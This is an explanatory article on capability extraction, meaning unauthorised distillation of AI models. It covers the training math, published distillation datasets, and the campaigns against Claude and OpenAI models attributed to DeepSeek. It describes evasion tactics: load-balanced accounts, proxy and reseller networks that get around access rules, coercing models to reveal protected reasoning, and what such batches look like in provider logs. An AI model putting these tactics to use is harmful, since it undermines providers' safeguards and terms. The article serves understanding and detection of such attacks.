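# Capability-extraction prompting and how it differs from normal use of AI models

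## What capability extraction is and why the choice of prompts matters

Capability-extraction prompting means sending an AI model large, planned batches of queries so that its answers can train another model in a chosen ability, such as reasoning or coding. It is an unauthorised form of distillation, the common and often legitimate practice of training one model on another's output. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, each published accounts of outsiders extracting capabilities from their systems, and three US agencies issued an advisory on the subject in September.

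### How one model trains another

A language model takes in text and writes a reply one small piece (a token) at a time, choosing each token using the probabilities it assigns to what might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the replies. The provider is the company that runs the teacher and sees the traffic, and an exchange is one request with its reply.

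The developer can use the replies in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the student to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another model, called a reward model.

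Distillation began as a way of shrinking models. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers trained a small network to imitate a large one, often by matching the probabilities the large network gave to every possible output, so that the small one could run on a phone. Outsiders cannot do that with a model like GPT-4, because its owner keeps its parameters private. The survey describes a shift towards carefully designed prompts that get the teacher, the model being imitated, to produce text showing a specific skill. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction. Developers with permission may be able to use a teacher's internal activations or probabilities, while those without it usually have only its outputs.

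### The objective, and who chooses q

Outputs are enough, as the arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning shows. The developer adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = average of −log p(y|x), with prompts x drawn from q and answers y drawn from the teacher

Here x is a prompt and y is the teacher's reply to it. The term p(y|x) is the probability that the student, given x, would write exactly y. Taking the negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero if the student is certain to write the teacher's reply, about 0.69 if the probability is one half, and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. The penalty for a reply of many tokens is the sum of the penalties for each token. The formula needs only text from the teacher, which any paying customer can get without access to the model's internals.

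The remaining symbol, q, is the distribution of prompts, meaning how often each kind of request appears in training. Whoever writes the prompts chooses this distribution. In practice, q takes the form of a batch, a set of prompts written or generated for one purpose and possibly spread over many accounts. A template, which is fixed wording with a different task filled in each time, can produce thousands of prompts with little effort.

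Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 prompts ask for help with broken code and the other 1,000 ask for poems. L is then 0.9 times the average penalty on code plus 0.1 times the average penalty on poems, so an improvement on code lowers L nine times as much as an equal improvement on poems. Performance on tax law does not affect L because no prompt covers it. If the proportions of code and poems were reversed, the same teacher would produce a quite different student. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt and in what volume (CNAS, 2026).

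In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the student to raise the average score of its own attempts, rather than to lower a penalty for departing from the teacher's answers. But the student still responds to prompts from some q that the developer chooses.

This control is limited because the same weights produce everything the student does, so training on one kind of task can change its performance on others. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a student that trains on many harmless coding and defensive security outputs and picks up skills that an attacker could also use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result depends partly on how many outputs the operators can obtain and how much computing power they have for training.

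The choice of q is also relevant to the providers' main safety objection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The objective gives one reason to expect this. A batch of coding problems contains few requests that the teacher would refuse, so the student gets few refusals to imitate. However, the student's developer can add its own safety training, and a company that distils its own model on a narrow batch faces the same shortage of refusals.

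Researchers were studying how to copy models through queries years before chatbots became widespread. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined model extraction as building a copy that agrees with the target almost perfectly "on an input space of interest", using only an application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to a service. They copied a simple classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries and a decision tree on BigML's with 1,150, both of which they had trained themselves to stand in for victims' models. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), which tests defences against distillation, researchers had extended the method by 2020 to models built on BERT, an early language model, and their copies performed nearly as well as the originals.

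The small classifiers of 2016 were easy to copy. In the simplest case, a classifier with d inputs has d+1 unknown numbers, and because the services returned precise confidence values, d+1 queries were very likely enough to solve for all of them. But no batch of queries can cover everything a person might ask a language model, so someone has to choose the "input space of interest", which is the same as choosing q.

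### What a query can yield

Several kinds of model output are worth collecting, including solved problems. OpenAI lists a model's answers, its reasoning, and its judgements about which answers are better and why. Anthropic adds new tasks, which operators can collect by the tens of thousands for reinforcement learning. A query to an agent, a model that carries out work by operating other software, can also yield a trajectory, which is the full record of its work on one task, including its tool calls and their results.

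The Frontier Model Forum sorts the methods under five headings of its own. Four of them correspond to particular kinds of material.

| What the teacher returns | Use in training the student | Forum's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Supervised fine-tuning on prompts and answers | Synthetic data generation |
| Reasoning traces | Supervised fine-tuning on the steps as well as the answer | Chain-of-thought exfiltration |
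| Judgements of other answers | Scores for reinforcement learning, or written criticism to imitate | Chain-of-thought critiquing; chain-of-thought autograding |
| New tasks | Problems for the student to attempt | No separate heading |
| Trajectories | Supervised fine-tuning on sequences of actions | No separate heading; the Forum treats agentic work as a target |

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Traces are valuable because they give a student model more to imitate. If the answer to a hard problem is a single number, the student has only a few tokens to imitate, but with the working included it may have hundreds, which show how to reach the number. OpenAI notes that traces can also contain information the final answer leaves out. Several providers therefore withhold traces or show only a summary, and a trace treated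 this way is called protected reasoning. The Forum uses "exfiltration" to mean prompting the model to write out its reasoning and collecting the results at scale.

Critiquing and autograding draw out the teacher's reasoning less directly. In critiquing, the operator gives the teacher a line of reasoning to criticize and improve, then infers from the corrections how the teacher structures a problem. Using one model to mark another's work is routine, but in autograding the operator also asks the grader for its criteria, how it spots an error, and how it weighs one fault against another.

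Under the fifth heading, "prompt generation for reinforcement learning", the Forum describes a method in which the operator sends the same prompts to teacher and student and trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell their replies apart. The operator then trains the student to produce replies that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's. The heading is misleading because it suggests that the teacher invents tasks, which is not what the Forum means.

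The Forum also lists four targets: mathematical or scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, multimodal processing (work with images, diagrams and other non-text material), and general reasoning. Each is in effect a region of q. An operator who wants a student with strong technical reasoning sends difficult science and mathematics problems, while one who plans cyberattacks might concentrate on advanced coding.

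The brief is weak evidence because it reports no incidents or measurements, and its publisher represents companies with a commercial interest in the subject. It does concede, against that interest, that every method on the list also has benign uses, and that this makes detection a significant technical challenge.

### Weight theft, jailbreaks and distillation with permission

Capability extraction gives the operator a different model, with its own weights and perhaps a different design, that behaves like the teacher on the tasks in the batch, whereas stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself. Extraction also doesn't require a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group observes in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that thieves of advanced technology traditionally had to break into a company's computers, but anyone with legitimate API access can try to clone selected abilities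 of a model offered as a service. OpenAI likewise said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database.

Capability extraction and weight theft are not entirely separate, because queries can also recover some of a model's weights. *DistillGuard* describes how researchers in 2024 used carefully constructed queries to recover projection layers from production language models. According to the paper, distillation is still the more practical threat to language models because it works with standard fine-tuning tools and requires no knowledge of the target's architecture.

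Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A jailbreaker wants that particular reply, but in extraction a single reply is of little use, and most of the replies may be ones the provider willingly sells, such as a corrected function, a proof or a marked essay. The two practices overlap when the operator wants protected reasoning, because the prompt must then get past a restriction. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attempts to "coerce" Gemini into showing reasoning that users normally see only in summary. Even then, the operator wants training material rather than forbidden content.

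Distillation with permission may use the same technique throughout. The Frontier Model Forum defines authorised distillation as distillation within a company, or from an open-source model whose licence permits it. That definition is slightly too narrow, because Google Cloud offers distillation services, and CNAS notes that OpenAI provides distillation tools to enterprise customers, who are outsiders working with a closed model. As an example of in-house distillation, CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, which distilled its premium model into smaller versions and released their weights.

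Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's rules, which are of two kinds. Terms of use restrict what customers may do with the outputs. Google Threat Intelligence Group states that distilling Gemini without permission violates Google's terms. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Access rules restrict who may be a customer. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a request from such a company can break the rules regardless of what it asks or how the answer is used. One way around an access rule is a proxy network, a group of accounts that a reseller or other intermediary uses to pass on requests from hidden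 end users.

Even the harshest official account, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique in AI research. It objects to covert, large-scale distillation that breaches terms of service. Academic researchers had long treated the transfer of skills from proprietary models to open ones as a normal subject of study. Xu and colleagues present it as a way to widen access to AI, while urging readers to comply with the legal terms that govern the models. IBTimes UK writes that the allegations about GPT-6 Astra mainly concern possible breaches of service agreements, not conduct that a court has established.

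Providers have difficulty identifying extraction because the text of a prompt does not show the customer's purpose or whether they have permission. Two customers can send the same coding problem and receive the same answer, and one pastes it into a product while the other adds it to a training set for a rival model. The provider sees only the exchange and has to infer the rest. If it wrongly treats the first customer as an extractor, that is a false positive.

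### Who uses which name

The terms for this practice differ mostly in how strongly they imply wrongdoing. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "model extraction attacks", the older research term, interchangeably with "distillation attacks". Anthropic prefers "distillation attacks" and "illicit distillation". Both companies also use "capability extraction". OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and CNAS usually use "adversarial distillation", while the three US agencies write of "malicious" and "industrial-scale" distillation. Researchers have not settled on one term. The bibliography of *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) alone contains titles with "model extraction", "model stealing" and "unauthorized distillation".

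American policy documents also vary in their terminology. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum on "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation". The day before the memorandum came out, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act but uses the term "model extraction attacks" in its text.

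## How openly published training sets were made by querying stronger models

The companies that report extraction have not published the prompts in full, so outsiders cannot see what the batches looked like, but academic researchers have released whole training sets along with the code that produced them. Much of this work was not extraction, because several teams queried models whose weights anyone can download, and one team trained the same model it had queried. Still, all of them had to choose a distribution of prompts, and they published their reasons.

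### From 175 seed tasks to 52,000 instructions

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) set out to teach OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program then drew eight instructions from the pool, usually six written by humans and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and had GPT-3 continue the list.

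GPT-3 next labelled whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers, and wrote example inputs and outputs for it. For classification tasks, the researchers had it pick the answer first and then write an input to match, because when it wrote the input first, its examples were biased towards one answer. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.

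To keep the pool varied, the program rejected any new instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one was 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual balanced form it is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in text 1 + words in text 2)

"Write a poem about rain" and "Write a poem about snow" share four of their five words, so they score 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8 and the program would discard the second. Because the filter compares only wording, it would keep "Compose some verses on snowfall", which means nearly the same as the second prompt but shares no words with either.

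The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in API charges. One author checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were right in every part. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained with human demonstrations. In a separate human evaluation, training on about 16,000 instructions produced most of the gain.

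Because the teacher and the student were the same model, this training could not add ability from another model. It mainly taught GPT-3 to respond to a request instead of producing irrelevant or repetitive text. In a variant closer to ordinary distillation, Wang and colleagues kept their prompts, had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, and trained GPT-3 on those. The resulting model did 10% better in human evaluation.

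*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) applied the recipe with separate teacher and student models. Starting from the same 175 seeds, the team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate examples and trained LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on them. According to Stanford's notes on the code, the team cut costs by requesting 20 instructions at a time, taking one example for each instead of two or three, and dropping the special handling of classification tasks. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or under one cent each, and training cost less than $100.

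Five of the student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89. This is weak evidence that the models were equally capable, because the judges had built Alpaca and were comparing answers to everyday requests such as writing an email. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They also noted that OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, and they restricted Alpaca to academic research.

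The Microsoft researchers who built Orca (2023) asked the teacher model for explanations as well as answers. They did this through system messages, which are standing instructions placed before the user's prompt. A multiple-choice question could then yield a paragraph of working instead of a single letter. In a provider's logs, such a batch would appear as the same few system messages repeated across many unrelated tasks.

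### Copying style and copying ability

Alpaca's near tie suggested that a cheap copy might match an expensive model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on two kinds of ChatGPT output.

The broad set needed no new queries, because people had already posted the material online. It combined about 50,000 conversations from the site ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. The narrow set imitated Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar pairs.

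Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs from student models trained on the broad set as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, these models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations didn't improve their scores on these tests.

The student models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA originally did the same 13% of the time, rising to 81% after training on the largest set. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors in these answers.

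Training on the narrow set worked better. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 20 to 27 with narrow data but fell to 15 with broad data. ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 17 to 22 with narrow data and fell to 10 with broad data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying the whole model.

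That gain may overstate how much knowledge the student acquired. The benchmark gives credit only for exact matches, and the researchers had asked ChatGPT for answers of just a few words. A student's score could therefore rise if its replies became brief, or fall if they became conversational, even if it knew the same facts. The researchers attributed some of the drops elsewhere to a clash between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

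The student models' outputs became less toxic as they were trained on more broad ChatGPT data, because they also imitated ChatGPT's habit of declining questionable requests. This complicates the argument that distilled models lose safeguards, at least when the training data is broad.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gains most of its ability in pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mostly helps it use what it already has. If so, imitation should work better when the student model is already strong. They tested models only up to 13 billion parameters and did not study long reasoning traces.

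### A thousand hard questions

By 2025, stronger student models were available, and some teacher models output their reasoning as well as their answers. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, each paired with a reasoning trace and answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were mathematical, but the pool also included Olympiad science, law-school admission questions and problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exam in probability. Gemini wrote a trace and an answer for every question. The researchers then cut the pool in three stages:

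- For quality, they dropped failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
- For difficulty, they removed every question that the future student or a smaller Qwen model could already solve, which left 24,496.
- For diversity, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject. A program repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring long traces, which the researchers took as a sign of a hard problem. The final set covered 50 subjects.

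Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, in which the researchers stop the student from ending its reasoning and append the word "Wait".

They also tested other ways of choosing 1,000 questions. A student trained on a random selection scored 36.7% on AIME. Spreading the questions evenly across subjects without regard to difficulty gave 26.7%, the same score as before training. Using all 59,000 questions gave 53.3%. The gaps were much smaller on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the student trained on the random selection scored 90.6% and the one trained on the chosen thousand scored 93.0%.

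AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the full set's lead over the chosen thousand is one problem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from the full set scoring 13 points worse to 20 points better. The experiment therefore supports choosing hard and varied questions over choosing at random, but it cannot show that the other 58,000 were worthless.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the student model to a great deal of reasoning, which the thousand examples then activated. This hypothesis is consistent with the 2023 account of fine-tuning. It would also help explain why wrong answers did so little damage, even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the final set correct.

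### Controlled comparisons of data recipes

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to study the choice of data more systematically. In a typical experiment, they changed one step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight maths, code and science benchmarks. The table gives some of the comparisons.

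| Step | Alternatives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best of 27 sources / weakest | 38.8 / 21.6 |
| Mixing code sources | Top 2 sources / top 16 | 41.3 / 36.4 |
| Checking maths answers | Random selection / answers approved by a GPT model | 41.6 / 40.0 |
| Teacher for maths | QwQ-32B / DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 / 41.6 |

The source of the questions mattered most, but choosing hard questions also helped. For code, the best method was to have GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty, then keep the hardest questions. For maths and science, the best method was to have a model answer each question, then keep the questions with the longest answers. The best filters improved average scores over random selection by about 4% for maths and 6% for code.

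Other results went against common practice. None of the methods for removing bad answers gave a significant improvement. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on several benchmarks. Collecting several answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so the final recipe used 16 answers per question.

The finished set had 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The next table compares the trained student models with the models they started from. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. Each team ran its own evaluations, so small differences between the papers' scores mean little.

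| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none added | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

The smaller student scored higher than the larger one on AIME, but it needed 1,200 times as many examples. Guha and colleagues also found that scores generally kept rising as the training set grew. A thousand well-chosen questions can bring out a good deal of ability in a strong student, but someone who wants to extract as much as possible from a teacher still has reason to send it a very large number of questions.

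### Successors in 2026

Members of the same project moved on to agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected trajectories of a model working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it could run commands. Their default teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

They compared 95 methods of producing tasks, using 10,000 trajectories for each. The choice of method again had a large effect. On a 100-task sample of SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software projects, the student scored 32.3% with the best-ranked method and 0% with the worst.

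The earlier preference for one or two sources did not fully hold here. Training on tasks from the top source alone made the student model good at fixing software but poor at general work in a computer terminal, and mixing the top four sources gave a better balance. Rewriting tasks to make them harder did not reliably help. Selecting tasks on which GPT-5 gave long responses raised scores by about three points over random selection.

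According to OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent 32B* (2026), the released model's page, the team kept only trajectories in which the teacher took at least five turns. Training on the final 100,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's average on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, tried to avoid generating full traces that they would later discard. They first had the teacher write only the first 100 tokens of reasoning for each question and measured the penalty that a slightly altered copy of the student gave to those tokens. They treated a high penalty as a sign of difficulty and dropped the easier questions. The teacher then wrote 1,000 tokens for each remaining question. The researchers grouped questions with similar patterns of penalties, since these would teach the student much the same thing, and sampled evenly across the groups.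 The teacher wrote full traces only for the selected questions.

With this method, 5,000 examples matched a set of 89,000 maths examples from OpenThoughts, and 7,500 beat it by 2.5%. The larger set is the same size as the maths portion of an early OpenThoughts release, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with the later set of 1.2 million. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) reports that a similar approach beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods still select for difficulty and diversity, as s1 did, but they do so before the teacher has generated most of its output.

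### How the shared properties would appear in a provider's logs

The sets share several properties, though not every set has all of them. A provider could see some of these directly in its logs. When researchers run an open-weight teacher on their own computers, no provider sees the queries, so for those sets the question is how the same batch would look if someone sent it to a commercial service.

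Most of the later sets aim at one ability, or a few related ones, so their prompts would cover a narrow range of subjects. By comparison, of the examples Gudibande and colleagues sorted from their broad ChatGPT set, about 31% asked the model to generate text, 16% were general questions and 16% were coding, with smaller shares of brainstorming and chat. An account sending a batch like s1's would submit almost nothing but exam problems, although a tutoring company might do the same. Alpaca's prompts would not stand out this way, because its makers wanted it to follow instructions across many kinds of task.

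Selecting questions for difficulty would make the teacher's replies consistently long if the selection happened before the teacher answered. OpenThoughts used a cheaper model to screen the questions and sent the teacher only those that passed. Much of the selection for s1 happened after the teacher had answered, so Google would have received about 59,000 requests, many of them easy, for a final set of 1,000. With the 2026 method of Jin and colleagues, the provider's logs would contain many replies cut off after 100 tokens, fewer cut off after 1,000, and a small number of complete ones.

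Screening questions can also produce a lot of traffic, which may go to a different company from the one whose model writes the training answers. For s1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked two models' attempts at each question, which implies roughly 100,000 judgements. OpenThoughts filtered 3 million maths questions, using GPT-4.1-mini's answers only to identify the hard ones. A provider could therefore receive many exam questions or marking requests without seeing any of the answers used to train the student model.

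Wide coverage within the target ability can appear as an unusually even spread of topics, as in s1's random draws from 50 subjects. The absence of near-duplicates is a weak sign by itself, because unrelated people naturally ask different things. In the broad ChatGPT set, users' queries had an average similarity of 8% to their closest match on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, compared with 61% for a research collection of written tasks. Repetition can be a stronger sign. OpenThoughts' 1.2 million examples come from roughly 75,000 questions with 16 answers each, so the teacher would receive the same text 16 times.

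The provider sees little evidence that answers are being checked, because the customer checks them after the reply arrives. It might notice a large share of questions with a single definite answer, such as AIME problems, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Checking mattered less for supervised fine-tuning than one might expect, as shown by OpenThoughts' results and the many wrong answers in s1. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where a wrong score trains the student in the wrong direction.

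A uniform format is the easiest property for software to detect. Self-Instruct used four templates and Alpaca used a single new prompt to generate tasks, so thousands of their requests would share long passages of text. The number of turns in a conversation can be uniform too. All 6,000 of the narrow ChatGPT examples consist of one question and one answer, while the ShareGPT conversations run over several turns, as people ask follow-up questions or correct mistakes. Agent batches don't show this single-turn pattern, since every trajectory in the OpenThoughts set has at least five turns.

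## DeepSeek and Claude: asking for explanations, grades and rewrites

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of extracting capabilities from Claude. One was DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, by far the fewest of the three and about 1% of the 16 million total.

The prompts were requests for reasoning on a wide range of tasks, grades against a rubric (a written list of marking criteria), and "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, and it did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges involved each kind of request or how long the campaign lasted.

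According to Anthropic, the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, with identical patterns and coordinated timing. It took this as a sign of load balancing, in which an operator spreads work over several accounts to get more done, keep going if one account fails, and avoid detection. These signs suggest that one customer ran the accounts, but not who that customer was. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from the prompt. It claims high confidence in all three of its attributions and mentions other grounds, such as matching internet addresses and reports from other companies, without saying which applied to DeepSeek.

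Outsiders cannot check the link to DeepSeek's researchers because Anthropic kept the metadata private. The post also does not trace any of Claude's replies to a released DeepSeek model, so its explanation of their purpose is an inference from the prompts. The US agencies made their own claims about DeepSeek in September 2026.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Some of the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Anthropic says this effectively produced large amounts of chain-of-thought training data.

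Suppose the question is "What is the last digit of 7 to the power of 100?" and the finished answer is 1. If the operator asks for the reasoning, the teacher might write that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, that 100 is a multiple of 4, and that the last digit is therefore 1. The operator now has a question, a line of reasoning and an answer, a combination that the Frontier Model Forum calls a triplet.

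The explanation is correct, but it may not describe how anyone reached the answer. The teacher already has the answer and writes a plausible route to it. Whoever or whatever produced the answer may have used another method, made several false starts or remembered it. If the answer is wrong, the teacher may still write a convincing argument for it.

A reconstructed explanation can still be useful for training, even if the original solver used a different method. For example, a student model that learns to look for a repeating cycle of last digits can apply that method to new problems. But a reconstruction probably leaves out the search for a solution. A model that already has the answer has little need to try an approach that fails and then change course, so the student gets few examples of recovering from a mistake.

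Commentators disagree about how much such data is worth. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026), say that a model's internal reasoning is perhaps the most valuable thing an attacker can collect, citing DeepSeek's prompts as an example. But by Anthropic's description, those prompts asked Claude to compose an explanation, which is closer to a worked solution in a textbook than to Claude's protected reasoning. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers are very hard to train on unless the operator gets the reasoning tokens directly from the model. If he is right, explanations composed on request are a poor substitute for the model's actual reasoning.

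Many customers ask for the same thing. A publisher with an answer key may want worked solutions for a textbook, and a programmer may paste in a colleague's fix and ask why it works. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect requests that draw out reasoning for use as training data, and those tools have to avoid flagging such customers.

### Grades as a training signal

Anthropic says the grading requests used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning. In this arrangement, the student model writes the answers and the teacher model only grades them. For example, a rubric for replies to customer complaints might give up to four points for solving the problem, four for getting the facts right and two for courtesy.

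One widely used form of reinforcement learning has the student answer the same prompt several times and compares the scores within the group. Each answer gets a normalised advantage, which measures how far it is above or below the group's average:

A = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose Claude grades four answers 9, 7, 4 and 4. The mean is 6. The differences from the mean are 3, 1, −2 and −2, and their squares add up to 18. Dividing by four gives 4.5, whose square root, 2.12, is the standard deviation.

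| Answer | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 3 | 1.41 | Much more likely to write answers like this |
| Second | 7 | 1 | 0.47 | Slightly more likely |
| Third | 4 | −2 | −0.94 | Less likely |
| Fourth | 4 | −2 | −0.94 | Less likely |

In its simplest form, training then adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity larger:

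G = average of A × log p(y|x), with answers y written by the student

As before, p(y|x) is the student's probability of writing y. The student can increase G by making answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The first answer counts three times as much as the second. If every advantage were 1 and the teacher had written the answers, increasing G would be the same as reducing the supervised fine-tuning penalty L. Grading therefore lets the student learn from its own attempts, including bad ones, without copying Claude's text. In practice, developers also limit how much a single update can change the student.

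A consistently harsh grader does no harm here. If Claude took two points off every answer, the mean would also fall by two and the advantages would stay the same. If it gave all four answers the same score, the student would learn nothing from them. Inconsistent mistakes are more damaging. Had Claude overlooked the merits of the first answer and given it a 4, the advantages would have been −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, and training would have pushed the student away from its best answer.

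An operator might want a strong model as the grader because some tasks are hard to judge. CNAS points out that checking a simple sum doesn't take a capable reward model, but judging whether someone has converted a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking any features does. A program can grade tasks like the sum, but the operator's own models may lack the judgement needed to grade tasks like the conversion.

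In normal use, a company might have Claude grade its own customer-service chatbot. It sends the same rubric thousands of times, each time with a different reply to grade, and may well send several replies to one question to compare versions of the chatbot. Its traffic could look just like DeepSeek's. The difference is that the company puts the scores in a report, whereas an extractor uses them to train a model.

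### Rewriting sensitive questions

Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude write alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The post doesn't specify whether Claude was rewriting the questions or answering them evasively, but either could serve that purpose. For example, an operator could pair a question about an imprisoned dissident with a reply that discusses the country's legal system in general terms. Supervised fine-tuning on many such pairs would teach the student to deflect. The operator could also pair the question with a harmless version of it and train the student to answer that instead.

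These examples would add little to the student model's abilities. Many models can write a polite change of subject, so Claude's strength in reasoning or coding hardly matters here. The student would mainly learn a habit, and fine-tuning is good at teaching habits, as Gudibande and colleagues found when their student models took on ChatGPT's style. Anthropic generally describes distillation as a process that removes restrictions, but if Anthropic is right about the purpose of this request, the operator was collecting material to add one.

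Ordinary businesses also need their chatbots to deflect some questions. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to give opinions on an election, and a company that makes a homework helper for children may ask for gentle ways to deflect questions about violence. The subjects on Anthropic's list point more clearly to a Chinese developer than anything in the other two kinds of request, since Chinese chatbots have to avoid them. But a foreign firm that sells a chatbot in China might have the same need.

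### OpenAI's letter of February 2026

In a letter dated 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that OpenAI and other American companies had developed. The letter was addressed to the US House select committee on competition with China's ruling party. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs systematically. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025.

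Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter, which said that over the previous year Chinese actors had gone beyond extracting chains of thought to "more sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". These combined synthetic data generation with large-scale data cleaning and a form of preference optimisation. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese companies used networks of unauthorised resellers to get around its controls.

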